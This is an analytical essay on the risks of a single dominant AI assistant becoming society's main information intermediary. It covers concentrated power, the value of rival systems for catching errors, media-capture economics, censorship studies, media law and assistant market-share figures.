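# One dominant AI system between people and the world: concentrated power and the loss of rivals to compare

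## What it would mean for one AI system to stand between people and the world

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a product that uses an AI model to answer people's questions or act for them. People now take to assistants many of the questions they used to take to newspapers, libraries, search engines and advisers. One such system could in time become a single intermediary that supplies most of a society's information, shapes many of its decisions and sets the terms of its culture. Whoever controlled it would hold a great deal of power, and people would have no other system to compare it with to detect its errors or its slant (a consistent lean in its answers). Several rival systems are on sale today, so the concern is about where present habits lead.

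An intermediary is anything that stands between people and the sources of what they know, such as an editor or a search engine. The provider is the company or public body that runs an AI assistant or sells access to a model. The underlying model is the trained AI system that produces the output, and assistants with different brands may share one. On Google's search page, Google is the provider, and the product is the written summary at the top, called an AI Overview. The underlying model is Gemini 3, which Google made the worldwide default in January 2026, according to Press Gazette's *What Google AI Mode push means for publishers*.

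### From a list of links to one answer

For three decades, search engines answered questions with a ranked list of about ten web pages, each with a snippet of the page's own text. This was never neutral, because the engine set the order and people rarely look past the tenth result, and often not past the third. But readers still read what other people had written, and could see when two pages disagreed.

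An AI assistant usually runs a web search, fetches some pages and writes a single response from them, as *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) describes. It may also answer from what the model retained from training, without using any web page. The system, rather than the reader, therefore determines which pages count, how much weight each one gets, which disagreements are left out and how the answer is worded.

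Kirsten and colleagues put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI search systems in September 2025. Perplexity's Sonar drew on an average of 14 web pages per answer and AI Overviews on 9, while a version of GPT-4o for which searching was optional drew on fewer than one. Newer models may behave differently. On average, 53% of the domains behind an AI Overview did not appear in Google's top ten results, which can benefit readers, since few would have scrolled that far. In a small test that asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, AI Overviews got only one wrong, naming Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, the country. A page of links would probably have shown that there are two Georgias, but a one-line answer gives the reader no sign of the mistake.

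For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared above the links for 51.5% of the queries that best represent ordinary use and for 93.8% of political queries. On sensitive subjects, a third of the AI Overviews took a stance. The team also compared the sources in AI Overviews with those in ordinary search results, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of different sources in the two lists together. The average score was 0.18, slightly lower than the score for two lists of nine sources with three in common (3/15, or 0.2). The AI systems drew more on Google-owned content, and less on government and educational sites, than ordinary search did. This doesn't prove that anyone at Google intended the difference, but it is a reason to care who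 selects the sources.

Many users of Google's AI search appear not to follow the links it still provides. Business Standard's *Google is building AI fence around the internet it once championed* cites a Growth Memo study in which users never left AI Mode, Google's fully conversational search, in about 75% of sessions. Google fairly objects that the sample was small and the tasks artificial. However, The Straits Times' *Google boosts news and link visibility in AI mode* (2026), which reports Google's promise to move links higher in its AI answers, also cites a measurement by the consultancy Chartbeat that traffic from Google to news sites fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) claims over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode.

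### Four things an intermediary can do

An intermediary can answer, select, decide and act. Suppose a homeowner's gas boiler fails and she asks an assistant whether a heat pump would work in her 1930 house. If the answer is wrong, she may still find out from a neighbour or another website. She then asks who installs heat pumps nearby, and the assistant selects three firms out of perhaps twenty. She cannot consider the other seventeen because she never hears of them, and the assistant may have left them out for reasons that have little to do with their work. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the system could still reach their content.

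Next she asks which of the three to hire. The assistant chooses by weighing price, reviews and waiting time in a way she did not set. Then she has it book the firm, pay the deposit and apply for a public grant, and she receives only a confirmation. Each step makes it harder for her to catch a mistake.

For one household, relying on an AI system is mostly a convenience. Now suppose that the installers write their websites with the same system and the grant office uses it to screen applications. If the system held a mistaken belief about houses from the 1930s, it would pass that belief to the household, the installers and the grant office, and each would find that the others agreed. The phrase "single intermediary" describes this situation, which can arise without ill will from anyone.

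Acting is the least developed of the four. Press Gazette reported that the search agents Google announced in May 2026 track products, sports updates or new content on a subject. Researchers at Google expect much more. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts systems that pursue goals about knowledge without sustained human input and take on the work of journalists, teachers, makers of culture and archivists, though it says this depends on how much autonomy people grant. Systems working as archivists would affect what later generations can find at all. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) raises a nearer concern, that when one interface combines search, filtering, synthesis and presentation, people lose the occasions on which they used to check information.

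### Three senses of "one system"

People who fear a society with only one AI system may have quite different things in mind.

If one provider serves nearly everyone, they all depend on that company's decisions, though its products may still give different answers. Grossman and colleagues put the same queries to two Google products, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two products' lists of sources were less alike (a similarity of 0.11) than those of AI Overviews and ordinary search.

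Or many brands may run on one underlying model. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the UN Security Council in December 2024 that developers had published 85,000 models derived from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024). Meta had published Llama's trained parameters so that others could run and modify them. LeCun offered the figure as a sign of a thriving industry, but the derived models may all have inherited whatever Llama got wrong in its original training.

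Many models from unconnected makers may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text or consult the same pages. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a comparison of Google with four AI answer engines, found that the engines relied on concentrated, shared sources for questions about little-known brands. Shared sources do not prove shared mistakes (correlated errors), which must be tested for separately. LeCun sees an earlier common cause. At the VivaTech trade fair in June 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that the laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, and that the result is a monoculture. He was talking about research strategy, whereas in the debate over dependence the word means that many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike.

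A remedy for one of these conditions may not fix the others. For example, splitting a dominant company in two gives people little more to compare if both halves keep running the same model.

None of the three is a singleton, which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition concerns who rules, so a democratic world republic would count even if it had thousands of newspapers and as many AI assistants, because a singleton "need not be monolithic". Conversely, a country could get nearly all its information through one assistant while its courts remained free to fine the provider or shut the service down. Bostrom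 thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but the worry about mediation doesn't depend on his being right.

The two ideas overlap in one respect, the loss of outside examples. Bostrom notes that in a world of many states, a badly run state can fall behind its competitors, its people can emigrate, and the example of more flourishing societies can inspire reform. A bad singleton has no such outside example. People with a single intermediary would lose something similar on a smaller scale, because they could not see what a better answer looks like.

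### LeCun's argument from the press

LeCun has also made the best-known case for having many assistants, in much the same terms for more than two years. The fullest version is in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He first predicts that AI assistants will mediate every interaction people have with the digital world and that search engines will turn into dialogue systems. He then argues that none of these assistants can be unbiased. The interviewer suggests that the problem is the left-leaning politics of technology workers, but LeCun disagrees. He says a company with one product for everybody cannot satisfy everybody, because some group will find the product biased however the company tunes it. Democracies faced the same problem with newspapers, he says, and answered it with variety: "the press needs to be free and diverse". He adds that science,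 too, makes progress when people disagree.

LeCun also argues that only a few companies can afford to train a base model, so the way to get many assistants is to have open-weight models that any group can fine-tune, or train further, on its own material for its own purposes.

He repeated the case to the Security Council on 19 December 2024 and again in a keynote at the United Nations, which the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026) summarises. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said that people with a question already ask an assistant instead of going to a primary source. In March 2024 he was worried about companies on the west coast of the United States, and by June 2026 he had added Chinese companies. He had also left Meta by then and was promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for many countries to train a shared open model.

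The claim that no system can satisfy everyone seems right, even if LeCun's forecast does not fully come true. He had an interest in the argument in 2024, when he worked for the company that gave Llama away, but he has kept to it since leaving. His comparison with newspapers is weaker when applied to assistants fine-tuned from one base model. Rival newspapers send out their own reporters, whereas thousands of these assistants may be closer to local papers that print the same agency copy. They would vary in language and opinion but might repeat the same factual errors. Fridman also objected that voters on the left and right would each choose a model to their taste and drift further apart. LeCun replied that all systems could share a minimum set of guardrails, but these would do little about partisanship, even though they would keep out dangerous content.

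### Power, comparison and who has to judge

A few people or companies can hold most of the power while users can still compare different systems. The press argument, like most statements of the risk, treats concentrated power and the loss of rivals to compare as a single worry. Maddyness, reporting on LeCun's VivaTech appearance, mentions a decision that suspended foreign users' access to certain tools from Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude. Those users learned how much a single decision could take from them, but they could still put their questions to other systems and compare the answers. Bostrom imagines a more extreme case, in which a good singleton has complete power but deliberately keeps up a variety of societies within itself, so people would still have something to compare.

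People can also lose the ability to compare independent answers when no single company is in control. A country might have forty banks, towns and health services that each run their own assistant, all fine-tuned from the same open-weight model. No provider would have more than a few per cent of the users, and the model's maker could not change copies that others had already downloaded. If the model had a drug dose wrong, all forty assistants might give the wrong dose, and a careful patient who consulted three of them would be reassured by their agreement. A regulator who looked only at market shares would think the market was competitive.

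Several kinds of body have to make this judgement, and competition authorities have moved first. *Google tests AI Search opt-out as publishers battle zero-click web* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. In August, a group representing French daily newspapers complained to France's competition authority about AI summaries. Both cases concern what Google owes to publishers, not whether readers have another system to compare with. Governments have to consider that question for whole populations. LeCun said in 2024 that the French government would not accept three American companies controlling its citizens' digital diet, though this was his account of private conversations. A ministry that buys the same assistant for every school, or a hospital group that buys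 the same one for every ward, makes the same judgement on a smaller scale, perhaps without noticing.

Anyone judging this situation first needs to know why a rival system would reveal errors, since the whole case for keeping rivals rests on it. The second question is how much people depend on one system. If they depend on it very little, the remaining questions can wait. If they depend on it heavily, the third question is whether its rivals would fail independently, which counting them doesn't show. The fourth is whether damage is already under way, either slant or a narrowing of information and culture. The number of developers to allow comes late because it involves a real trade-off, and there is a serious case for having fewer. People must also be able to reach and use the rival systems, however many exist, to compare them in practice.

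## Why a rival system reveals errors that one system alone does not

A person usually can't tell from an AI assistant's answer alone that it is wrong, because the assistant words its mistakes as confidently as everything else. If a second assistant contradicts the first, she knows that at least one of them is mistaken. This is the starting point of the argument for keeping rival systems, much of which predates computers.

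In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that opinions need rivals to reveal their errors. He says that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he cannot be wrong. If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. More often it is partly true and supplies something the accepted view lacks. Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own beliefs. Mill thinks people are justified in relying on their best-supported beliefs only because anyone is free to attack them and nobody has yet succeeded.

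He adds that people have to hear the other side's arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. Asking one assistant to set out both sides of a question is much like asking the teacher. The assistant may present them well, but any information it lacks will be missing from both sides.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about markets in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He said a race would be pointless if everyone knew beforehand who would win. Competition is useful because it reveals facts that nobody knew at the start, such as which method costs least. So a ministry that tests five assistants, keeps the most accurate and cancels the rest will have no easy way to find out if its choice later falls behind.

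Hayek's argument needs some care when the product is information, because people who get a false answer may never find out, whereas people who buy stale bread find out when they eat it. They may then choose assistants for speed or a pleasant manner. Competition will then show which assistant they like, but somebody still has to compare the answers to find errors.

### Two systems and a thousand questions

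Suppose a health service asks one system 1,000 yes/no questions about drug interactions, and the system gets 100 of them wrong. Nothing in the answers shows which 100 are wrong. To find them, the staff would have to check all 1,000 answers, and 900 of those checks would find no error.

Now they add a second system that is also wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the first, so it is no more or less likely to be wrong when the first is. Of the 100 questions that the first system gets wrong, the second gets 90 right. Of the 900 that the first gets right, the second gets 90 wrong. The two therefore disagree on 180 questions, or 18%, including 90 of the first system's 100 errors. The other 10 errors stay hidden because two systems that are both wrong on a yes/no question give the same answer.

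When the systems disagree, someone still has to check with a pharmacist or a handbook to find out which is wrong, because in this example each is right in exactly half of the 180 cases. But the staff have far fewer answers to check. Checking those 180 would reveal 90 of the first system's errors, whereas a random 180 would contain about 18. The systems agree on the other 820 questions and are wrong on only 10 of them, or 1.2%, so agreement is also useful evidence that an answer is right.

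A third independent system with the same error rate could break the ties. If the staff followed the majority, they would get 28 questions wrong instead of 100. If they checked every question on which the systems disagreed, they would review 270 questions and catch 99 of the first system's 100 errors. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Real rivals are seldom equally good. The table keeps the errors independent and varies how often each system is wrong.

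| Leader's errors per 1,000 | Rival's errors per 1,000 | Disagreements | Leader's errors flagged | Disagreements in which the leader is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 90 of 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 300 | 340 | 70 of 100 | 79% |
| 20 | 100 | 116 | 18 of 20 | 84% |

A rival that makes three times as many mistakes still flags 70% of the leader's errors, but it also raises many more false alarms. The last row is more worrying. When the leader is very good, most disagreements are the rival's fault, so users will sensibly learn to ignore disagreements and will miss the 18 that matter. That is probably fine for a casual question, but a hospital has reason to keep checking.

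This arithmetic depends on the two systems making errors independently. If they failed on the same questions, they would never disagree. For the same reason, asking one system twice is a poor substitute for asking a second system. It may catch an error that varies between attempts, but not something false that the system learned in training.

Comparing answers also shows what one of them leaves out. If a second assistant had named a fourth installer, the homeowner would have known that her list of three was incomplete.

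### The price of silence

The errors discussed so far were accidental, but someone may want an error to go uncorrected. Capture means that someone controls an information source and uses it to hide or promote things in their own interest. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, worked out what capture would cost a government that cannot legally censor the press.

In their model, news outlets obtain proof that the government is bad. The government may offer each of them money or a favour to suppress it, and voters who see no bad news re-elect the government. Suppose there are six outlets, and one that published the story alone would attract the whole audience and earn £10 million. If all six published, they would share the audience and earn about £1.7 million each. Offering each outlet £1.7 million would not silence them all, because if five took the money, the sixth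 could refuse, publish alone and earn the full £10 million. Every outlet is in this position, so the government has to offer each of them £10 million.

Favours also cost the government more than they are worth to an outlet, because it has to disguise them or risk prosecution. Say it spends £1.50 for every pound an outlet receives. Silencing an outlet that would earn £10 million as the story's sole publisher then costs £15 million. If staying in office is worth £100 million to the government, it will pay £90 million to silence six outlets but not £105 million to silence seven, so with seven outlets voters will read the story. In general, the government silences the press when *n* × *τ* × *a* is less than *r*, where *n* is the number of outlets, *τ* is the government's cost per pound received, *a* is what an outlet would earn as sole publisher, and *r* is the value of staying in office.

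The outlets in this model can have the same politics and the same courage, as long as they have separate owners who each want the whole audience. The result also holds when the government offers interviews instead of money, because an interview is worth little to an outlet if every other outlet gets it too.

Ownership matters because it affects *τ*. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to influence, unless their governance protects them as the BBC's does. They also worry about outlets that belong to groups with other business interests. Until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and as a carmaker it stood to gain from limits on Asian imports. Large AI providers that also sell software and computing to governments look more like FIAT than like a stand-alone newspaper.

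The evidence for the model is thin. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under Alberto Fujimori, kept records of his bribes, and he paid the media about a hundred times what he paid judges and politicians. The economists who studied the records inferred that the media had been the strongest check on the government. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the top five newspaper owners held more than 75% of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 elsewhere, and corruption scored 3.5 instead of 2.4 on a scale that runs to 6. They call this evidence crude and don't claim that concentration caused the difference. A leader who has ruled for decades may well have concentrated the press himself.

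Two extensions of the model bear on AI. In one, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the government buys off the best-informed ones. Whether the story gets out then depends on the best-informed outlet the government can't afford. If it can afford six, the seventh-best outlet matters more than the best, which is a reason to value a second tier of weaker AI systems. In the other extension, politicians behave better when they expect the press to catch them, so a country without scandals may have either a very independent press or a very pliable one. Similarly, a regulator should not be much reassured that a dominant assistant has no known faults until it knows who would have found them.

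Someone who owns the only AI system can hide information without paying anyone. If there were rival systems, he would also have to pay their owners to keep quiet. The protection rivals give depends on the number of separate places where somebody could suppress the information. If forty banks, towns and health services built their assistants on one open-weight model, they would not count as forty separate places for a falsehood trained into the model before its release, because controlling the model's maker would take only one payment.

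The model may also overstate the price of an AI provider's silence, which depends on how much the provider would gain from frankness. A newspaper with a scoop sells more copies that morning, but an assistant answers people one at a time and in private, so a provider whose assistant is frank about a minister may gain few users by it.

### When rivals inform people and when they flatter them

Rivals can inform people even if none of them cares about the truth. Suppose a homeowner hears from a seller of heat pumps and a seller of gas boilers, who both have the same test reports and can withhold them but not forge them. Any report that helps one seller hurts the other, so one of them always has a reason to show it to her. If only the heat-pump seller came, she would have to notice that he never mentioned running costs and infer that he may be withholding an unfavorable report.

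*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses how buyers can learn the truth from sellers who have a stake in what the buyers believe. A buyer who knows what a seller wants and what the seller could have disclosed can sometimes get the truth from that seller alone, by treating silence as bad news. Competition between sellers with opposed interests protects less shrewd buyers, which probably means most people most of the time.

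Competition doesn't protect customers when the rivals want to hide the same thing. Neither of two competing sellers will tell a customer that insulating her loft might let her put off buying anything. AI providers may likewise attack one another over price and quality while all playing down a fault their products share.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) gives a more general condition under which competing parties are sure to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each party must be able to add to what the others reveal and so bring about any more informative result. If only one party can run the decisive test, the condition isn't met, and competition may leave people knowing less than collusion would. Each AI provider is in that position with its own training data and internal tests. A rival can contradict an assistant's answers,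 but it can't disclose how the other company built the assistant.

Both theories assume that the evidence shown is genuine. AI assistants can state falsehoods as easily as truths, so the theories apply best when an answer cites a source the reader can open.

Audiences may also prefer to hear what they already believe. *The Market for News* (2005), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, models such readers, and Besley and Prat acknowledge that more independent outlets can mean more bias in such a market. Each outlet picks its audience and serves that audience's prejudices. Lex Fridman described much the same thing when he objected to LeCun that people on the left and right would each choose an assistant to their taste.

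In a different model, by Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, readers want the truth but judge a newspaper's quality partly by whether it fits what they already think. Newspapers then slant their news to seem reliable. Besley and Prat note that competition reduces the slant in this model. It is hard to know which model fits AI assistants better, since a user who goes back to an agreeable assistant may want comfort or may think it is the most accurate.

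Even when every news outlet panders to its audience, someone who reads several can piece together a fairer picture than any one of them offers. Mill likewise admitted that free discussion often hardens partisans, but thought it benefited calmer bystanders. A regulator or a hospital can act as such a bystander by putting the same questions to several AI systems and publishing the differences, to help people who will never use a second one.

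### A Russian channel and an experiment in Beijing

In Russia's parliamentary elections of 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared the vote in areas with and without the signal. They argue that access to the channel was more or less accidental after accounting for measurable differences between the areas. They estimate that NTV lowered the vote for the government party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

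These are large effects for one channel. Using data on individuals, Enikolopov and colleagues also found in a 2009 working paper that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after controlling for how those people had intended to vote a month earlier. The channel had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news. This fits the idea that a rival source matters most to people who have nothing else to compare.

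But the study measured how people voted, which doesn't show whether their beliefs were accurate. A channel independent of the government can still be slanted, so some viewers may have swapped one slant for another. The rival also didn't last. By 2006, according to Besley and Prat, state-controlled companies owned every national broadcaster in Russia, although the constitution of 1993 guarantees a free press and forbids censorship. Their model implies that a single independent channel costs less to silence than several.

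Students in Beijing could get news from plenty of rival sources, but hardly anybody read them. China blocks many foreign news sites, yet tools for getting around the block cost at most $25 a month, and some were free. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what would happen if students were given such a tool for free.

According to their September 2018 draft, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities and set aside the 331 who already used such tools. They gave a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free subscription for 18 months. Separately from this assignment, they spent four months encouraging a random two-thirds of the same 1,476 to visit foreign news sites. For the first two months they sent newsletters that described the sites and explained that these sites often report sensitive events differently. Over the next two months they gave four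 quizzes that paid $2.50 for a right answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students given the tool without encouragement activated it, though setup took less than a minute. By comparison, 86% of other students given a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Even among those who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

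The newsletters also had little effect, but the quizzes changed students' behavior. Students with both the tool and the encouragement began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, compared with an average of 12.9 minutes for the paper's paying subscribers in the United States. Most of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and about 23% of these students paid to renew their access at the end of the experiment.

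Reading the site also changed their views. On a scale that combined knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3% lower than that of students without the exposure, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford.

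Before the experiment, nearly 70% of the students had declined to say that they completely trusted the central government. They had grounds for suspicion and a free tool, but they still didn't look at the foreign sites. Chen and Yang doubt that fear was the main reason, since a few dollars were enough to change the students' behaviour. They think the students underestimated what the sites were worth until they had used them for a while. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

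The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption in Besley and Prat's model that every voter learns the news once one outlet publishes it. When a student learned of a sensitive event from foreign news, her roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving many more students free access would still leave most of them uninformed. If all the students also got the encouragement, enough of them would read and talk about the news for it to reach everyone.

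These were students at selective universities under an authoritarian government, and about a quarter of them left the study before the last survey, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for AI assistants. But with AI assistants too, a rival that people could use but don't probably protects them very little. Users of a popular assistant may have even less reason than the students to look elsewhere, since most of them don't suspect that anything is missing.

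### Checking against the world instead

People can catch some of an AI system's errors without a second system. Cooks find out whether a recipe works, pharmacists know which drugs not to combine, and courts can call witnesses. People don't need a second system where a test is quick and easy. For example, anyone with an atlas can see that Atlanta is not the capital of the country of Georgia.

Many answers get no such test. The homeowner won't know for years whether the heat pump was a good choice, and she will never see how the alternative would have turned out. In Besley and Prat's model, voters face a similar delay, because they have to judge a government before they feel the effects of its wars or infrastructure investments. Omissions are harder still to notice, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them.

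Expert time is also scarce. In the drug example, the pharmacists still settled the 180 disagreements, but with the second system's answers, they knew which questions to focus on. Used this way, a rival makes other checks more efficient. The comparison is quick, since a computer can put 1,000 questions to another system in an afternoon.

The bigger difficulty is that the outside checks may come to depend on the assistant. The pharmacist starts looking up drug interactions with it because it is faster than the handbook. The handbook's editors use it to draft their next edition. An expert witness writes her report with it, and a clerk uses it to summarise the report for the judge. Each step is reasonable, and everyone involved would say they still check. But if the assistant had an interaction wrong, a patient who asked the pharmacist and a lawyer who opened the handbook would both find the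 mistake confirmed.

A useful way to test a check on the system is to suppose the system is wrong and ask whether the check would then give a different result. A blood test would, and so would a handbook printed before the system existed. A pharmacist who looks up the answer in the same system would not. An institution could ask this about each of its controls, and would have to ask again every year or two as its staff change how they work. Physical measurements should stay independent longest, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on a language model, though people decide what to measure partly based on what they have read.

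### What media law protects

Democracies have long used the law to keep the public exposed to more than one view. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) describes two methods: speech rights, which let dissenters into the debate, and media regulation, which goes further and affects what the audience hears. The fairness doctrine, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1969 and regulators later dropped, required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on matters of public importance. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012) that formal access to the channels is not enough, and that programmes as a whole should reflect, as far as possible, "the variety of opinions encountered in the society".

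Merger control can serve the same end. Besley and Prat cite an OECD meeting at which national regulators agreed that media pluralism was paramount, but also that competition authorities often avoid considering it in mergers because it is hard to measure, they lack the expertise, and they fear political pressure. Besley and Prat propose that regulators ask whether any change in the industry leaves more or fewer independent producers of news, and whether the government can do them favours more or less easily as a result. A regulator could ask nearly the same questions about a merger of AI providers or a large government contract with one of them.

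Abiri and Towfigh are much more pessimistic about the older remedies. They argue that a right to speak does nothing about the systems through which people form and frame what they say. Media regulation deals with editorial choices by identifiable people, whereas a generative model has no editor and no single decision for a court to review. Its assumptions come from its training text, which is mostly in English and mostly Western. On their account, later training and filters change what the model produces but not what it has learned. They also think media law rests on the assumption that varied knowledge already exists and only needs a channel to the public. If one system has already shaped that knowledge, opening another channel won't restore the variety.

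This last argument describes the same process as the pharmacist and the handbook, but across a whole culture, and it seems right as a warning about a society with a single intermediary. The claim that there is no editor goes too far. People write the instructions and filters that providers add to a finished model, which Abiri and Towfigh themselves mention, and people at Google decide how AI Overviews choose their sources.

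A fairness doctrine could be written for assistants, but Mill's objection would still apply because one system would be presenting both sides. Rules on the number of independent owners would suit assistants better, though counting owners would overstate the protection if their systems made the same mistakes.

Abiri and Towfigh want the law to cover how AI models are trained, including the choice of data and the methods developers use to align a model with human values. They don't offer a full proposal, but they point to research designs that might make one feasible. In one design, a base model draws on a pool of smaller models, each trained on the knowledge and norms of a particular community. That could make a dominant system's answers much more varied, though its owner could still switch off any of the smaller models.

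## Measuring how much a society depends on one system

By September 2026, ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants was 31% by daily app users, 56% by website visits, and 81% by website visits and app sessions together. None of these figures measures how much of what people know comes through ChatGPT. A regulator can start by counting users, which is easiest, and then look at how people divide their attention.

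### Counting users

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app and web use, counts how many different people use each assistant. Its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) says ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* reports from the same data that ChatGPT's share was 46.4% by the end of May, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million. Other competitors, such as Grok and DeepSeek, had less than 5% each, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

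The concentration index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of these shares. ChatGPT contributes about 2,153, Gemini 767 and Claude 106, for a total of 3,026. The other assistants divide the remaining 15.6%. They would add almost nothing if there were a great many of them, and about 75 if there were as few as the 5% ceiling allows, so the index lies between about 3,030 and 3,100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, which here is a little over three.

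The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Being in such a market is not illegal, but the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A merger of ChatGPT and Claude, with market shares of 46.4% and 10.3%, would raise it by about 956 (2 × 46.4 × 10.3).

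*State of Web 2026* explains that Sensor Tower removes duplicates among a brand's app users, mobile visitors and desktop visitors. The resulting count has two weaknesses as a measure of dependence. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is still counted once for each, and someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who asks fifty a day.

### Counting visits

Counting visits gives more weight to heavy users. Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimates how often people open each assistant's website. Graphite, a marketing agency, adds Similarweb's estimates of mobile app sessions to these website visits. The HHI figures in the table are calculated directly from the published shares.

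| Unit of count | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different users, app and web (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030–3,100 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 3,920 | 2.6 |
| Website visits and mobile app sessions (Graphite) | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 6,720 | 1.5 |

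The website figures come from Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), which notes that they leave out apps and assistants built into other products. This understates use of Microsoft's Copilot the most, because people use it inside Windows and Office without visiting a website. The Graphite shares come from *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026).

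Phone use accounts for most of the gap between the last two rows. About 89% of the sessions Graphite counted were on mobile devices, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September but only 5.9 billion website visits, so around nine in ten sessions came through its app. Gemini's 5% is about 3.8 billion sessions a month, of which 2.6 billion were website visits. That leaves very little app use for a product with 662 million users. One possible reason is that many people reach Gemini through Gmail, Android or Chrome, without opening a separate app that Graphite could count.

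ChatGPT also leads in time spent. In *State of AI 2026* (2026), Sensor Tower's Yuwen Huang reports that people spend about 215 minutes a month each on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the user numbers gives ChatGPT roughly 71% of the three assistants' combined time, compared with 55% of their combined users. The 71% is approximate because the minutes and the user numbers may not cover exactly the same devices.

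The lowest figure, 31%, is the analytics firm Apptopia's estimate of ChatGPT's share of daily users across AI apps, reported in Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. All of these firms sell data or marketing services, and their numbers are all estimates.

A regulator also has to decide what belongs in the market. If Google's AI Overviews count as an AI assistant, Google has the most users, because the number it claims for them is more than twice ChatGPT's. There is a good case for counting them, since people ask them questions and read the answers, but a careful regulator would calculate the shares both ways.

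### More rivals, and more use

Use of AI assistants became less concentrated in ChatGPT in 2025–26. Sensor Tower figures reported by Digital Applied (2026) put ChatGPT's share of users at 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% a year later and 46.4% in May 2026. Its share of website visits fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, while Gemini's rose from 13.6% to 25.0% and Claude's from 2.3% to 9.6%. Over the same eleven months, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from about 5,400 to 3,920 for website visits. Even Graphite's count implies that ChatGPT's share of sessions fell from about 89% to 81% in a year, because its sessions grew by 24% while those of all six assistants combined grew by 37%.

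ChatGPT, the first popular assistant, has so far not kept the whole market, contrary to what some people expected, but it lost share only because its rivals grew faster. Sensor Tower projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. Society has probably come to depend less on ChatGPT relative to its rivals, but more on it relative to newspapers, teachers and libraries.

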